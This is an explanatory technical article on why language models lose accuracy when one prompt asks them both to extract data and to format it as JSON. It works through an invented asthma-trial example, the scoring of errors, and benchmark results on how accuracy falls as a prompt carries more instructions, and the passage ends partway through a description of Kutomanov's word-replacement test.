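# Why language models lose accuracy when they extract and reformat data in one prompt, and how splitting the task helps

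## What a combined extraction and formatting prompt asks of a model

Structured extraction uses a large language model, a program that continues text, to find facts in a document and return them in a form that other software can read. A hospital might use it to turn discharge letters into database rows, and an accounts department might do the same with invoices. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, count it among the most common uses of language models. In their standard version of the task, the model receives a text, a question about the text, and a specification of the format for the answer. The simplest approach is a one-step prompt, which contains all three. This often works, but when it fails, the output may not parse, may lack fields, or may be correctly formatted but contain wrong information. It is hard to tell how much of that failure comes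 from requesting the facts and the format together and how much would happen anyway.

### JSON and schemas

The usual format is JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, describes it as a text format for serialising structured data, which means writing the data as text that another program can use to rebuild it. JSON has four simple kinds of value (strings, numbers, booleans and null) and two containers. An object, in curly brackets, holds pairs of names and values. An array, in square brackets, holds an ordered list of values. The syntax is small but strict. A quotation mark inside a string needs a backslash before it, a whole number cannot start with an extra zero, and null must be in lower case. JSON has no date type, so a date must be written as a string, and the standard doesn't specify that string's format.

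A schema specifies which fields a JSON output must have, their types, and how they nest, none of which JSON itself determines. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the most familiar language for writing schemas, treats a schema as a list of rules that determines which JSON documents belong to a set. A program called a validator checks whether a document belongs. Under the draft, validation may depend only on the schema and the document being checked, so a validator given records extracted from a clinical trial report cannot check them against the report. It can confirm that a sample size is an integer, but not that the number is correct.

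### A trial report with three patient groups

Take an invented asthma trial in children. The report on it fills one page and describes three groups of patients. The sentences that matter are these:

> Three hospitals enrolled 412 children with asthma. The hospital in Lyon, France, recruited the high-dose group and opened enrolment on 3 March 2021. The hospital in Porto, Portugal, recruited the low-dose group and opened enrolment on 14 June of the same year. The hospital in Graz, Austria, recruited the placebo group, whose follow-up ended on 30 September 2022. The three groups had 162, 128 and 122 patients respectively. Mean age was 7.2 years in the high-dose group and 6.9 years in the low-dose group. The Graz hospital recorded ages in months, and the mean there was 78.

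Someone building a database of trials wants one record for each group, with five fields in each record, which makes 15 values. The prompt might run as follows, with the report pasted in underneath:

> Extract the patient groups from the report below. Return a JSON object with a single key, "groups", that holds one record per group, in the order the report introduces them. Give each record exactly these fields, in this order: group_name (string), sample_size (integer), mean_age (number, in years), country_code (two-letter ISO code), enrolment_date (the day enrolment opened, as YYYY-MM-DD). Write null for any value the report does not give. Return only the JSON.

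The correct output is:

```json
{
  "groups": [
    {
      "group_name": "high-dose",
      "sample_size": 162,
      "mean_age": 7.2,
      "country_code": "FR",
      "enrolment_date": "2021-03-03"
    },
    {
      "group_name": "low-dose",
      "sample_size": 128,
      "mean_age": 6.9,
      "country_code": "PT",
      "enrolment_date": "2021-06-14"
    },
    {
      "group_name": "placebo",
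      "sample_size": 122,
      "mean_age": 6.5,
      "country_code": "AT",
      "enrolment_date": null
    }
  ]
}
```

The prompt is only five sentences long, and nothing in it is exotic. Taken apart, it still contains about fourteen requirements (one could merge or divide a few of them):

1. Find every patient group, and nothing that isn't one, such as the trial as a whole with its 412 children.
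2. Write one record for each group.
3. Keep the records in the report's order.
4. Use the five field names exactly as given, with none missing and none added.
5. Keep the fields in the stated order.
6. Give the group name as a string.
7. Give the sample size as an integer.
8. Give the mean age as a number, in years.
9. Give the country as a two-letter code.
10. Take the date on which enrolment opened, and no other date.
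11. Write that date as YYYY-MM-DD.
12. Write null where the report has no value.
13. Put the records inside an object, under the key "groups".
14. Produce valid JSON with no text around it.

The number of separate requirements that a prompt asks a model to meet at once is its instruction load.

### Four jobs in one prompt

These requirements belong to four different jobs. One is locating, which means finding where the report states a value. This is easy for most of the 15 values. The hard case is the placebo group's enrolment date, because the model has to establish that the report doesn't give one, even though the sentence that introduces the group contains a date for something else.

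Binding means attaching each value to the right record and field, so a correct value on the wrong record is a binding error. The figures 162, 128 and 122 appear in a row, and a reader can match them to their groups only by the order of the three earlier sentences. The mean of 78 belongs to the placebo group because Graz recruited that group, a fact the report mentions three sentences earlier.

Normalising means converting values from the report into the form the database uses. Here 78 months becomes 6.5 years. "14 June of the same year" becomes 2021-06-14, with the year taken from the previous sentence. Austria becomes AT, though a careless guess would give AU, the code for Australia.

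Serialising is what remains: brackets, commas, quotation marks and field names, all in their places.

Singh and colleagues describe structured extraction as closer to "retrieval-plus-transpilation" (transpilation is translation from one formal notation into another) than to open-ended problem solving, because the facts are already in the text. That is a fair description of locating and serialising, but it leaves out the two jobs in between, which require most of the thinking in the trial report. Once the values are settled, an ordinary program can serialise them without error, and it can handle many date formats and country codes as well. It is much harder to write a program that can work out which group the 128 belongs to in a sentence that uses "respectively".

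### One token at a time

A language model extracts and formats data in a single pass unless the set-up leaves room for a draft in between. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a bit of punctuation. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) write this probability as p(x_t | x_<t), the chance of token x_t given all the tokens before it. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Ordinary generation never goes back to change a token.

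The whole trial report is in the prompt, so the model can use all of it from the first token of its answer, but it cannot use anything it has yet to write. When it reaches "mean_age" in the placebo record, it has to write 6.5 next, because the prompt leaves no room to write "78 divided by 12" first.

Field order therefore matters when a model writes a JSON object, though it needn't matter when a program reads one. Bray's standard defines an object as an unordered collection, and a program that reads the trial records can treat them as the same data whether the group name comes first or last. But when a model writes the record, each field depends on the fields before it. If the group name comes first, the model can use it when filling in the other four values, instead of having to fill them in before it has written which group they describe.

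In a worked example from Singh and colleagues, the schema puts only some of its fields in a useful order. The question is whether two film directors share a nationality, and the schema lists three fields: the directors with their nationalities, a yes-or-no verdict, and "reasoning". A model that follows this order has already written both nationalities when it reaches the verdict, which helps, but the reasoning comes after the verdict and can only justify it. A sample schema in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its schema feature, puts the reasoning steps before the answer.

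The fields don't always come out in the order the builder wrote them, either. OpenAI's interface follows the order of the schema, but according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for the Claude models, required fields come first and optional ones last. With Claude, an optional notes field at the top of a schema will therefore come out after the required values it was meant to help the model prepare.

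### Three ways to obtain the format

When a prompt only asks for JSON, as the trial prompt does, nothing enforces the format. Anthropic warns that the output can have invalid syntax, missing fields or inconsistent types. Training has made these failures rarer. On OpenAI's 2024 test of complex schemas, a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored below 40%, while a newer model reached 93% through training alone. OpenAI still considered that too unreliable to build on.

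The provider can also enforce the format. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes two modes. JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON. Schema mode, the newer feature, ensures that the output fits the builder's schema, and it raised the 2024 model's schema compliance from 93% to 100%. Schema mode also restricts the schema itself. For example, the outermost value must be an object, so the three trial records sit under a "groups" key instead of in a bare array.

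Schema mode works by constrained decoding. The provider turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are allowed. After every token, software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, the model can't produce another opening bracket partway through a field name. After "sample_size", the grammar allows any integer, so 162, 128 and the trial's total of 412 are all equally legal. When OpenAI launched the feature, it warned that a model may still make mistakes within the values.

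A badly drawn schema can even force a mistake. OpenAI requires every field to be present, so the way to allow for a missing value is to let the field's type be either a string or null:

```json
"enrolment_date": {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"}
```

If the builder leaves null out of the schema, constrained decoding rules out the only correct answer for the placebo group. The model then has to write a date, and it could easily use the end of follow-up.

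Both companies warn that the guarantee has exceptions: output may not fit the schema if the model refuses on safety grounds or reaches its length limit. Anthropic adds that a value from a fixed list can come back with different capitalization. Anthropic's version also adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, that explains the expected format. So a builder who never mentions JSON in the prompt still sends the model formatting instructions, as well as constraining its tokens.

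The remaining route is forced function calling. Function calling, or tool use, lets a model request an action from outside software, such as a weather lookup, by writing the function's name and arguments in JSON. For extraction, a builder defines a function whose arguments are the fields of the trial records and requires the model to call it. The function doesn't have to exist, because the builder only needs the arguments. Forcing the call doesn't by itself guarantee that the arguments fit the schema. On Claude models, that guarantee requires another setting, which Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes as the same kind of token-level constraint.

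Forcing a function call was a popular method but is becoming less common. According to Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, the newest large Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return an error when a request forces a call. For these models, Anthropic suggests either naming the function in the instructions and letting the model choose whether to call it, or using schema mode. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, still accepts forced calls.

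### Thinking mode

Another drawback of forced calls is that they skip thinking on the Claude models that still accept them in the current default mode. Thinking mode is a setting in which a model writes a reasoning trace before its visible answer. Lee and colleagues call the trace a "scratchpad". Because the model generates text token by token, every token of the answer can depend on the trace. A model that thinks can write down that Graz means placebo and that 78 months is 6.5 years before it opens the first bracket of its answer.

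Many current models normally think before they answer. According to Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, thinking is on by default in the Claude 5 models, although the amount varies with the request and a simple one may get none. OpenAI lets builders set the level of effort, but they can't turn reasoning off entirely in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Builders pay for the hidden reasoning tokens as output, and these tokens count towards the length limit, so a long trace can leave a truncated JSON object or none at all. Because a single call to such a model may already include a drafting stage, evidence from models without one doesn't automatically apply to one-step prompts. Singh and colleagues, for instance, switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it.

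Splitting the task means dividing the four jobs between two or more model calls, or between a call and an ordinary program. In a two-step pipeline, one call extracts the values and writes them as free text, then a second call or a program formats them. A developer can also split the extraction, using separate calls for different fields, records or parts of the document.

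## Recognising the errors and scoring them

Whether a split helps depends on which errors it removes, so a builder needs to tell them apart. The table below lists nine errors that can appear in the trial output. Some cause a failure in the parser, the program that reads text as JSON, and others cause the output to fail validation against the schema. The rest show up only when someone compares the output with an answer key. The examples assume a schema that requires the "groups" key and all five fields, fixes each field's type, limits country codes to two letters and allows null for the date.

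| Error | Example in the trial output | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Text around the JSON | "Here are the three groups:" before the first bracket | Parser |
| Parse failure | No comma after "sample_size": 162 | Parser |
| Wrong top-level key | The records sit under "results" instead of "groups" | Validator |
| Missing field | The low-dose record has no country_code | Validator |
| Wrong type | "mean_age": "7.2", a string instead of a number | Validator |
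| Other schema violation | "country_code": "FRA" | Validator |
| Empty list | "groups": [] | Validator, if the schema sets a minimum length; otherwise answer key |
| Wrong or invented value | AU for Austria, or an enrolment date for the placebo group | Answer key |
| Binding error | 128 patients in the high-dose group and 162 in the low-dose group | Answer key |

### Errors of format

Broken JSON has become rare, at least in models from the large providers. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, put a schema in the prompt without enforcing it and validated 3,997 outputs from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Of these, 1,126 failed, only one of them because the JSON was broken. In 681 cases the model had wrapped valid JSON in a Markdown code fence, the triple backticks that chat programs use to set off code. A few lines of code can strip a fence, but only 48% of the fenced outputs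 passed after Verma stripped them. Nearly all the rest had a text field longer than the schema allowed. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, so another mix of models could give quite different proportions.

Models with similar failure rates can also need different fixes. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed on about 16% of attempts. When they failed, GPT-4o usually returned the schema itself instead of data, while Sonnet mostly exceeded length limits slightly. When Verma checked the same Sonnet outputs against looser limits, all 18 length failures passed. Schema compliance therefore depends partly on how strict the schema is.

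A missing field is harder to interpret. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, requires null wherever the document leaves a field unanswered. If the placebo record has no enrolment_date field, the output breaks that rule, but the model may have been right that the report gives no date. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold-spray coating drawn from research articles, a field could likewise be absent because the article didn't report it or because the model had missed it. The right data could also appear under the wrong field name. A trial record with "n": 162 in place of "sample_size": 162 has one missing field and one extra field, although the model found the number.

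### Binding errors

A model can put a value in the wrong place because it misreads the text or because it loses its place while writing the output. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the writing alone. They gave models 48 complete records, with explicit rules for grouping them, and asked for the same records as nested JSON. Gemma 4 12B (12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model) kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Almost all the misplaced values they could trace had moved with the rest of their record.

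A swap of two sample sizes looks different because the other fields stay where they belong. That pattern fits a misreading of "respectively" better than a slip in writing. A model is also probably unlikely to misplace values when it writes only three records in a flat list. With 16 records instead of 48, nearly all the values kept were also placed correctly, and two larger models placed over 99% of values correctly even with 48.

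### Scoring two faulty outputs

Suppose the model returns this:

```json
{"groups": [
  {"group_name": "high-dose", "sample_size": 128, "mean_age": "7.2",
   "country_code": "FR", "enrolment_date": "2021-03-03"},
  {"group_name": "low-dose", "sample_size": 162, "mean_age": 6.9,
   "enrolment_date": "2021-06-14"},
  {"group_name": "placebo", "sample_size": 122, "mean_age": 6.5,
   "country_code": "AT", "enrolment_date": null}
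]}
```

The first output parses, but the validator reports two errors, a string where the schema requires a number and a missing country code. It doesn't detect that the sample sizes of the first two groups are swapped, because 128 and 162 are both integers. Correcting the two reported errors, with the number 7.2 and the code PT, produces a second output that passes the schema but still has the swapped sample sizes. Checking that the groups add up to the trial's 412 children wouldn't reveal the swap either, because it leaves the total unchanged.

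Value accuracy is the share of values in the answer key that the output has in the right place. Singh and colleagues define it by paths. A path is the address of a single value, such as groups.0.sample_size for the first group's size (JSON tools usually count from zero). If G is the set of paths in the answer key, and key[p] and output[p] are the values at path p, then

value accuracy = (number of paths p in G where output[p] = key[p]) / (number of paths in G).

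The first output has 11 of 15 values right, or 12 if the scorer ignores types and accepts "7.2". The second has 13 of 15. Precision is the share of returned values that are right, recall is the share of the answer key that the output got right, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The first output returns only 14 values, so its precision is 11/14 and its recall is 11/15.

| Score | First output | Second output |
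|---|---|---|
| Passes the schema | No | Yes |
| Value accuracy | 11/15 = 73% | 13/15 = 87% |
| Value accuracy, types ignored | 12/15 = 80% | 13/15 = 87% |
| Precision | 11/14 = 79% | 13/15 = 87% |
| Recall | 11/15 = 73% | 13/15 = 87% |
| F1 | 76% | 87% |
| Values present anywhere in the output | 13/15 = 87% | 15/15 = 100% |
| Records entirely right | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Whole output right | No | No |

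The row for values present anywhere follows Zhang and colleagues, who score values kept separately from values correctly placed. The second output keeps 100% of the values and places 87% correctly, so the binding error is 13 percentage points.

Scoring rules can change these figures a great deal. Singh and colleagues give an output zero for all its values if it breaks the schema, reasoning that a production system would reject it. That rule lowers the first output's score from 73% to 0% and the average for the two outputs from 80% to 43%. Their paths also include a record's position in the list. If a model returned three perfect records but put the low-dose group first, it would get credit only for the placebo record, 5 values out of 15. Penalising the wrong order is reasonable here, because the prompt specifies one, but many extractions don't need a particular order.

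*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) gives partial credit of a fifth of a point for a number written as a string, which would raise the first output from 11 points to 11.2. For strings, credit depends on edit distance, the number of characters one would have to change, and a string that differs by no more than 10% gets full marks. This rule is meant to forgive spelling errors and is poorly suited to dates and codes. If the scorer divides the distance by the length, as is usual, 2021-06-15 counts as fully correct when the answer is 2021-06-14, because only one of the ten characters differs.

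### Valid output with wrong values

Singh and colleagues' Structured Output Benchmark shows how far compliance and accuracy can differ. They tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about short Wikipedia passages, with a median of four fields per schema. They added 209 questions on scanned documents and 115 on recorded meetings, and supplied everything as text so that vision and speech recognition wouldn't affect the results. In the main test, nothing enforced the schema. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-5.4 complied with the schema 99.97% of the time and got 82.5% of values exactly right, but only 48.6% of its outputs had every value right.

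The 16 models with more than 97% compliance got 17–25% of values wrong. Singh and colleagues give the range as 17–31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which complied only 85.8% of the time. Much of that model's deficit comes from the rule that gives zero to invalid outputs. Dividing its value accuracy, 69.3%, by its compliance gives about 81% for the outputs that passed, close to GPT-5.4's figure. The 81% is more useful to a builder who can enforce the schema.

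Some of the 17–25% comes from differences in wording. Exact matching rejects "United States" where the key has "American", and a free-text "reasoning" field, like the one in the sample schema, is unlikely to match exactly. GPT-5.4 scores 88.7% on a softer measure that gives credit for shared words. The team estimates that the answer key also has mistakes in about 3% of text records. Other errors are clearly real, as when one model gave a product's target age as 25 to 35 years although the meeting transcript said 15 to 35. The best value accuracy was 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings, whose transcripts were about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages. The company's own model, Interfaze-Beta, was among those tested but did not come first on any of the three sources.

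In other tasks, too, models can get the format right but the content wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models turn restaurant orders into JSON. The strongest produced schema-valid output every time, but only about 80% of its orders had the correct content. Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, found that small local models followed the required format nearly 100% of the time but often chose the wrong diagnostic code. In early models, formatting lagged behind answer quality instead. Xia, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FoFo*, found that Mistral 7B nearly matched GPT-3.5 on a test of answer quality but followed complex formats only 47% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-3.5.

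### Moving errors from structure to values

How a builder asks for JSON affects which errors appear. Tenckhoff and colleagues wrote five office scenarios, such as sick leave and equipment loans, and had GPT-4o generate 199 emails for each. They ran 22 open models, plus GPT-4o for reference, on all 995 emails with each of five prompting strategies. The strategies differ in whether the prompt contains the schema and a worked example, and in whether JSON mode or schema mode is on. The table gives totals across models, roughly 22,000 outputs per strategy. One output can add several errors to the middle two columns.

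| Strategy | Outputs entirely right | Wrong values and extra fields | Missing fields and values | Failed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON mode only | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema in prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema in prompt, JSON mode | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Schema mode only | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Schema in prompt, schema mode | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

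JSON mode alone did worst, which is unsurprising because the prompt did not include the field names. The two strategies with the most correct outputs both put the schema in the prompt, and one also used schema mode. Adding schema mode cut failures from 1,597 to 18, but wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652.

Part of that rise comes from how errors are counted. A failed output has no values to count as wrong, whereas the same output forced to fit the schema may have several. But this can't explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 14B, which failed on only one of the 995 emails when the schema was just in the prompt. With schema mode, the number of entirely correct outputs still fell from 433 to 364. GPT-4o made at least one error on 473 emails without schema mode and 555 with it.

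Singh and colleagues found less harm from enforcing the schema. When they tested three models on the meeting transcripts, value accuracy fell by 0.7 points for one and rose by 2.2 and 3.3 points for the others. Their test covered only 115 records and used larger commercial models, so the two results may not conflict.

The balance between missing and wrong values also depends on the documents. Each email in LLMStructBench contains all the facts the schema requires in a few sentences. Nearly every faulty output from the larger models had at least one wrong value. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* covers extraction for meta-analysis, which pools results from earlier studies. The facts in this task are scattered through long papers. Missing fields made up 87.8% of errors and incorrect values 10.3%, such as a control group of 32 patients when the paper reported 17. A benchmark of short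 messages may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model will overlook in a long report.

### Scoring linked facts

Scores also fall when a scorer counts whole records instead of single values. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested five models on 52 full research papers from five fields, including medicine and civil engineering. For some queries, the models had to extract one kind of fact, such as the sample size. For others, they had to extract tuples, which are sets of linked facts such as a population with its country and sample size. A tuple counts only if every part matches the answer key and comes from the right paper. Another language model judged the matches, and its judgments agreed with those of two human annotators in 85% of the sampled cases where the annotators agreed with each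 other.

The judge applied three standards. The strict one accepts only exact equivalents, the medium one also accepts answers with extra detail, and the lenient one accepts answers with less detail as well. The table shows mean F1 across the five models.

| Query | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts about the study | 53.4 | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| Tuples about the study | 20.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
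| Single facts about methods and variables | 56.1 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Tuples about methods and variables | 35.8 | 42.5 | 47.2 |

On the medium standard, which Tan and colleagues treat as the main one, F1 falls from about 65 for single facts to about 43 for tuples. They conclude that assembling facts into records is a major source of error. The figures allow a duller explanation. If a model gets each of two facts right 65% of the time, independently, it will get both right 42% of the time, even if it never attaches a fact to the wrong record. (This is only a rough guide, because F1 isn't a probability and some tuples have more than two parts.)

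The results for individual queries also support this. Averaged over the models, the population scores about 41 alone, 36 with the sample size, 51 with the country and 42 with both. Every tuple about the study includes the population, so that one hard-to-word field may account for most of the drop. On the lenient standard, the drop shrinks to 7 points for these tuples but remains about 20 points for methods and variables. That is too large to be explained by level of detail, though multiplication alone would still produce a drop of that size. To show that binding causes the drop, a scorer would have to count correct values placed in the wrong tuple.

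Small errors do more damage when someone uses the extracted data for a calculation, because a single missed or duplicated item is enough to make a count wrong. Tan and colleagues also asked the models for exact statistics over a whole set of papers, such as the number of countries or the mean sample size. The models got 39.0% of these right for facts about the studies and 2.3% for methods and variables.

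All these scores come from outputs that Tan and colleagues had already repaired. Before the repair, format compliance varied widely between models. When each prompt contained one paper, 65.4% of outputs from Qwen3.5 9B and 41.5% from the 122B version were malformed, mostly because the list was under a key such as "result" or "data" instead of "answers". When each prompt contained all the papers from a field, the rates were 16.9% and 10.3%, and the usual fault was an empty list under the right key. The larger Qwen model did better in both setups, but size doesn't predict compliance across families. Gemma 4 31B had no malformed outputs, while MiniMax-M2.5, with 229 billion parameters, had 2–3% and GPT-5.4 had 2–5%.

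### Which errors the combined request can explain

Parse failures, wrong types (such as a number in quotation marks), wrong top-level keys and text around the JSON occur only when the prompt asks for a format. A second call that only converts finished notes to JSON can make the same mistakes, so combining extraction and formatting isn't necessarily the cause.

Any extraction can contain wrong or invented values, and the figures in trial reports are a common source of them. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude extracted 1,873 items from ten randomised trials and got 94.77% right, but only 78% of the items on patients' baseline characteristics. Its main errors were in numbers of participants. Asking for those numbers in a sentence instead of an integer field wouldn't make it easier to tell which count belongs to which group.

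The remaining errors could have either cause. If the placebo group's mean age comes back as 78, the model may have missed that Graz recorded ages in months, or the format may have left it no room to do the division. An empty list may mean that the model found nothing or that it closed the bracket too early. The swapped sample sizes could come from a misreading or, in a much larger output, from the writing. Scoring the JSON alone can't settle these cases. A builder also has to run the same extraction in plain text, on enough documents to even out chance differences between runs, and score both sets of answers against the same key. Errors that are just as common in the plain-text answers aren't due to the format.

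## How accuracy changes as a prompt carries more requirements

The trial prompt contains about fourteen requirements, most of them easy on their own. If a model meets each requirement with probability p and its slips are independent, it meets all n requirements with probability p^n. At p = 0.98, that is 75% for 14 requirements and 55% for 30. On this "independent slips" account, a long prompt fails more often only because it has more requirements to miss, and the model is no worse at any one requirement than it would be if that requirement stood alone.

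Under the load account, p, the chance of meeting each requirement, also falls as the prompt carries more requirements. A model might meet each requirement 98% of the time when there are 15 of them but only 96% of the time when there are 30. Its chance of meeting all 30 is then 0.96^30, or about 29%, compared with 55% if p had stayed at 98%.

The two accounts predict different results from splitting a prompt. Suppose a builder divides 30 requirements equally between two prompts, and each prompt succeeds 74% of the time. Both succeed 0.74 × 0.74 = 55% of the time. Under independent slips, a single prompt with all 30 requirements would also succeed 55% of the time. Under the load account, it would succeed only 29% of the time, so splitting nearly doubles the success rate, entirely because p is higher in the shorter prompts.

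Real splits don't divide the requirements this cleanly, because some have to appear in both prompts, and the second call has to copy every value from the first unchanged, which the one-step prompt never required. If slips are independent and p is constant, a split that adds one requirement to each prompt lowers accuracy slightly, from 55% to 52%.

A single accuracy figure can't distinguish the accounts. GPT-5.4's results on the Structured Output Benchmark fit p^n well. It gets 82.5% of values right, so four independent values (the median number of fields) would all be right 46% of the time, close to the measured 48.6%. But the 82.5% might already be lower than it would have been with one field at a time. Testing this requires measuring accuracy on the same kind of requirement both alone and alongside others.

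### One to ten instructions

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested how accuracy changes as a prompt carries more instructions, using a benchmark called ManyIFEval. They took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, and gave each one between one and ten extra instructions on features like keywords, length, bullet points and capital letters. A program checked whether the answer followed each instruction. The task stayed the same as the instructions increased, and the team combined only instructions that one answer could satisfy together.

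The table shows eight of the twelve model configurations. The two "expected" columns are calculated by raising the average success rate per instruction to the tenth power.

| Model | Success per instruction, alone | Success per instruction, ten at once | All ten met, expected from "alone" | All ten met, expected from "ten at once" | All ten met, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
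| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 66% | 43% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Both explanations are partly right, in proportions that depend on the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, independent slips account for most of the loss. They alone would reduce joint success from 95% to 60%, and the small fall in per-instruction accuracy reduces it further to 48%. For Qwen2.5 72B, the fall in per-instruction accuracy matters more. GPT-4o is in between. Its per-instruction accuracy drops from 94% to 85%, which cuts the chance of a fully compliant answer from 54% to about 20%, so per-instruction scores can understate the loss.

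Averages are a crude measure here because some instructions are much harder than others. When given a single instruction, GPT-4o always included a title or avoided commas as asked, but it used a particular character the required number of times in only 62% of cases. Harada and colleagues therefore multiplied the success rates of the individual instructions for six of the models. For prompts with ten instructions, multiplying the rates measured for each instruction alone gave estimates that differed from the measured rate of following all ten by 34 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 2 points when they used the rates measured for each instruction alongside nine others. So failures on different instructions are close to independent, but they become more frequent when a prompt contains more instructions.

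Reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1 meet all ten instructions twice as often as DeepSeek-V3. Its reasoning trace went through the instructions one by one. The team also found that a language model is a poor judge of this kind of failure. When GPT-4o judged its own ten-instruction answers, it passed 66% of them, while the program passed 21% of the same answers.

### When requirements interfere with each other

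A falling p doesn't necessarily mean the model has reached a limit. Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that in tests like ManyIFEval, all the instructions apply to the same text, so each new one narrows the choices left for the others. This makes the task harder even for a perfectly attentive writer.

StyleMBPP, the second benchmark from Harada and colleagues, attaches as many as six style rules to short Python problems. When the only rule was to keep lines under 80 characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. With five other rules present, the figures were 2% and 20%. A conflict between that rule and the others seems a more likely cause than a general shortage of capacity, which would probably not affect one rule so selectively. GPT-4o's average per rule stayed at 92–94% however many rules were present, and it met all six 68% of the time,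 almost exactly the rate expected if it broke each rule independently. The models' programs passed their test cases about as often with six rules as with one.

Putting two rules in separate prompts may not help if they interfere because both constrain the finished output, since that output must still satisfy both. Splitting is more promising when one requirement applies to reading the source and the other to writing the output, such as matching 128 patients to the low-dose group and closing every bracket.

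### From ten rules to hundreds

IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, goes up to many more requirements. A model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's summary, the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. This percentage is p, the success rate on a single requirement, so p falls as requirements are added.

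Accuracy declined in three patterns. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly flawless up to a certain number of words, then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy at a steady rate. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost it exponentially, with the steepest losses at the start. Splitting the list would therefore barely help a model like o3 until the list passed its threshold, but would help GPT-4o even when the list was fairly short.

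When prompts carried many requirements, most errors were omissions. In an extraction task, an omission could appear as a missing field or record, or as a null or a guess if the schema requires every field. When the list had 150 to 200 words, models also missed later words noticeably more often than early ones.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, ran a comparable test on newer models in July 2026. The models wrote short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Each percentage below is the share of 160 essays that broke no rule, and the last column shows p^n for 40 rules if p stayed the same as it was with ten.

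| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 40 rules, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 12% |

Claude Sonnet 5's results are far from what we would expect if it failed each rule independently and at a constant rate. They imply that its success rate per rule fell from 99.4% with ten rules to 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Qwen 27B's results nearly match the constant-rate prediction. But the five permanent rules are harder than the word rules that make up the rest, so adding rules makes the average rule easier. If the success rate for each kind of rule had stayed constant, the results should have been better than those in the last column, so even Qwen 27B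 probably lost some accuracy because it had more rules to follow.

Kutomanov's objection also applies here, because fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is hard in itself. A model whose essays pass 94% of the time with ten such rules and 24% with 40 might do much better with 40 rules that don't each take up space in the essay.

The format of the rules made little difference. Eliav tested Markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and none was reliably best. One exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did much worse with prose and tables at 40 and 80 rules, where it often returned fragments of what looked like internal rule-checking instead of an essay. At 160 rules, moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message changed per-rule compliance by up to 8.7 percentage points, but compliance rose for some models and fell for others.

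### A test with independent rules

To separate the model's limits from the difficulty of the task, Kutomanov designed rules that cannot interfere with each other. Each rule replaces one word with another, for example "lake" with "stone", in a text of random nouns. Whether one replacement is right does not affect what the others require, and the text has no meaning to preserve. Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,958 such tasks with up to 256 rules each, which made 642,430 replacements to check.

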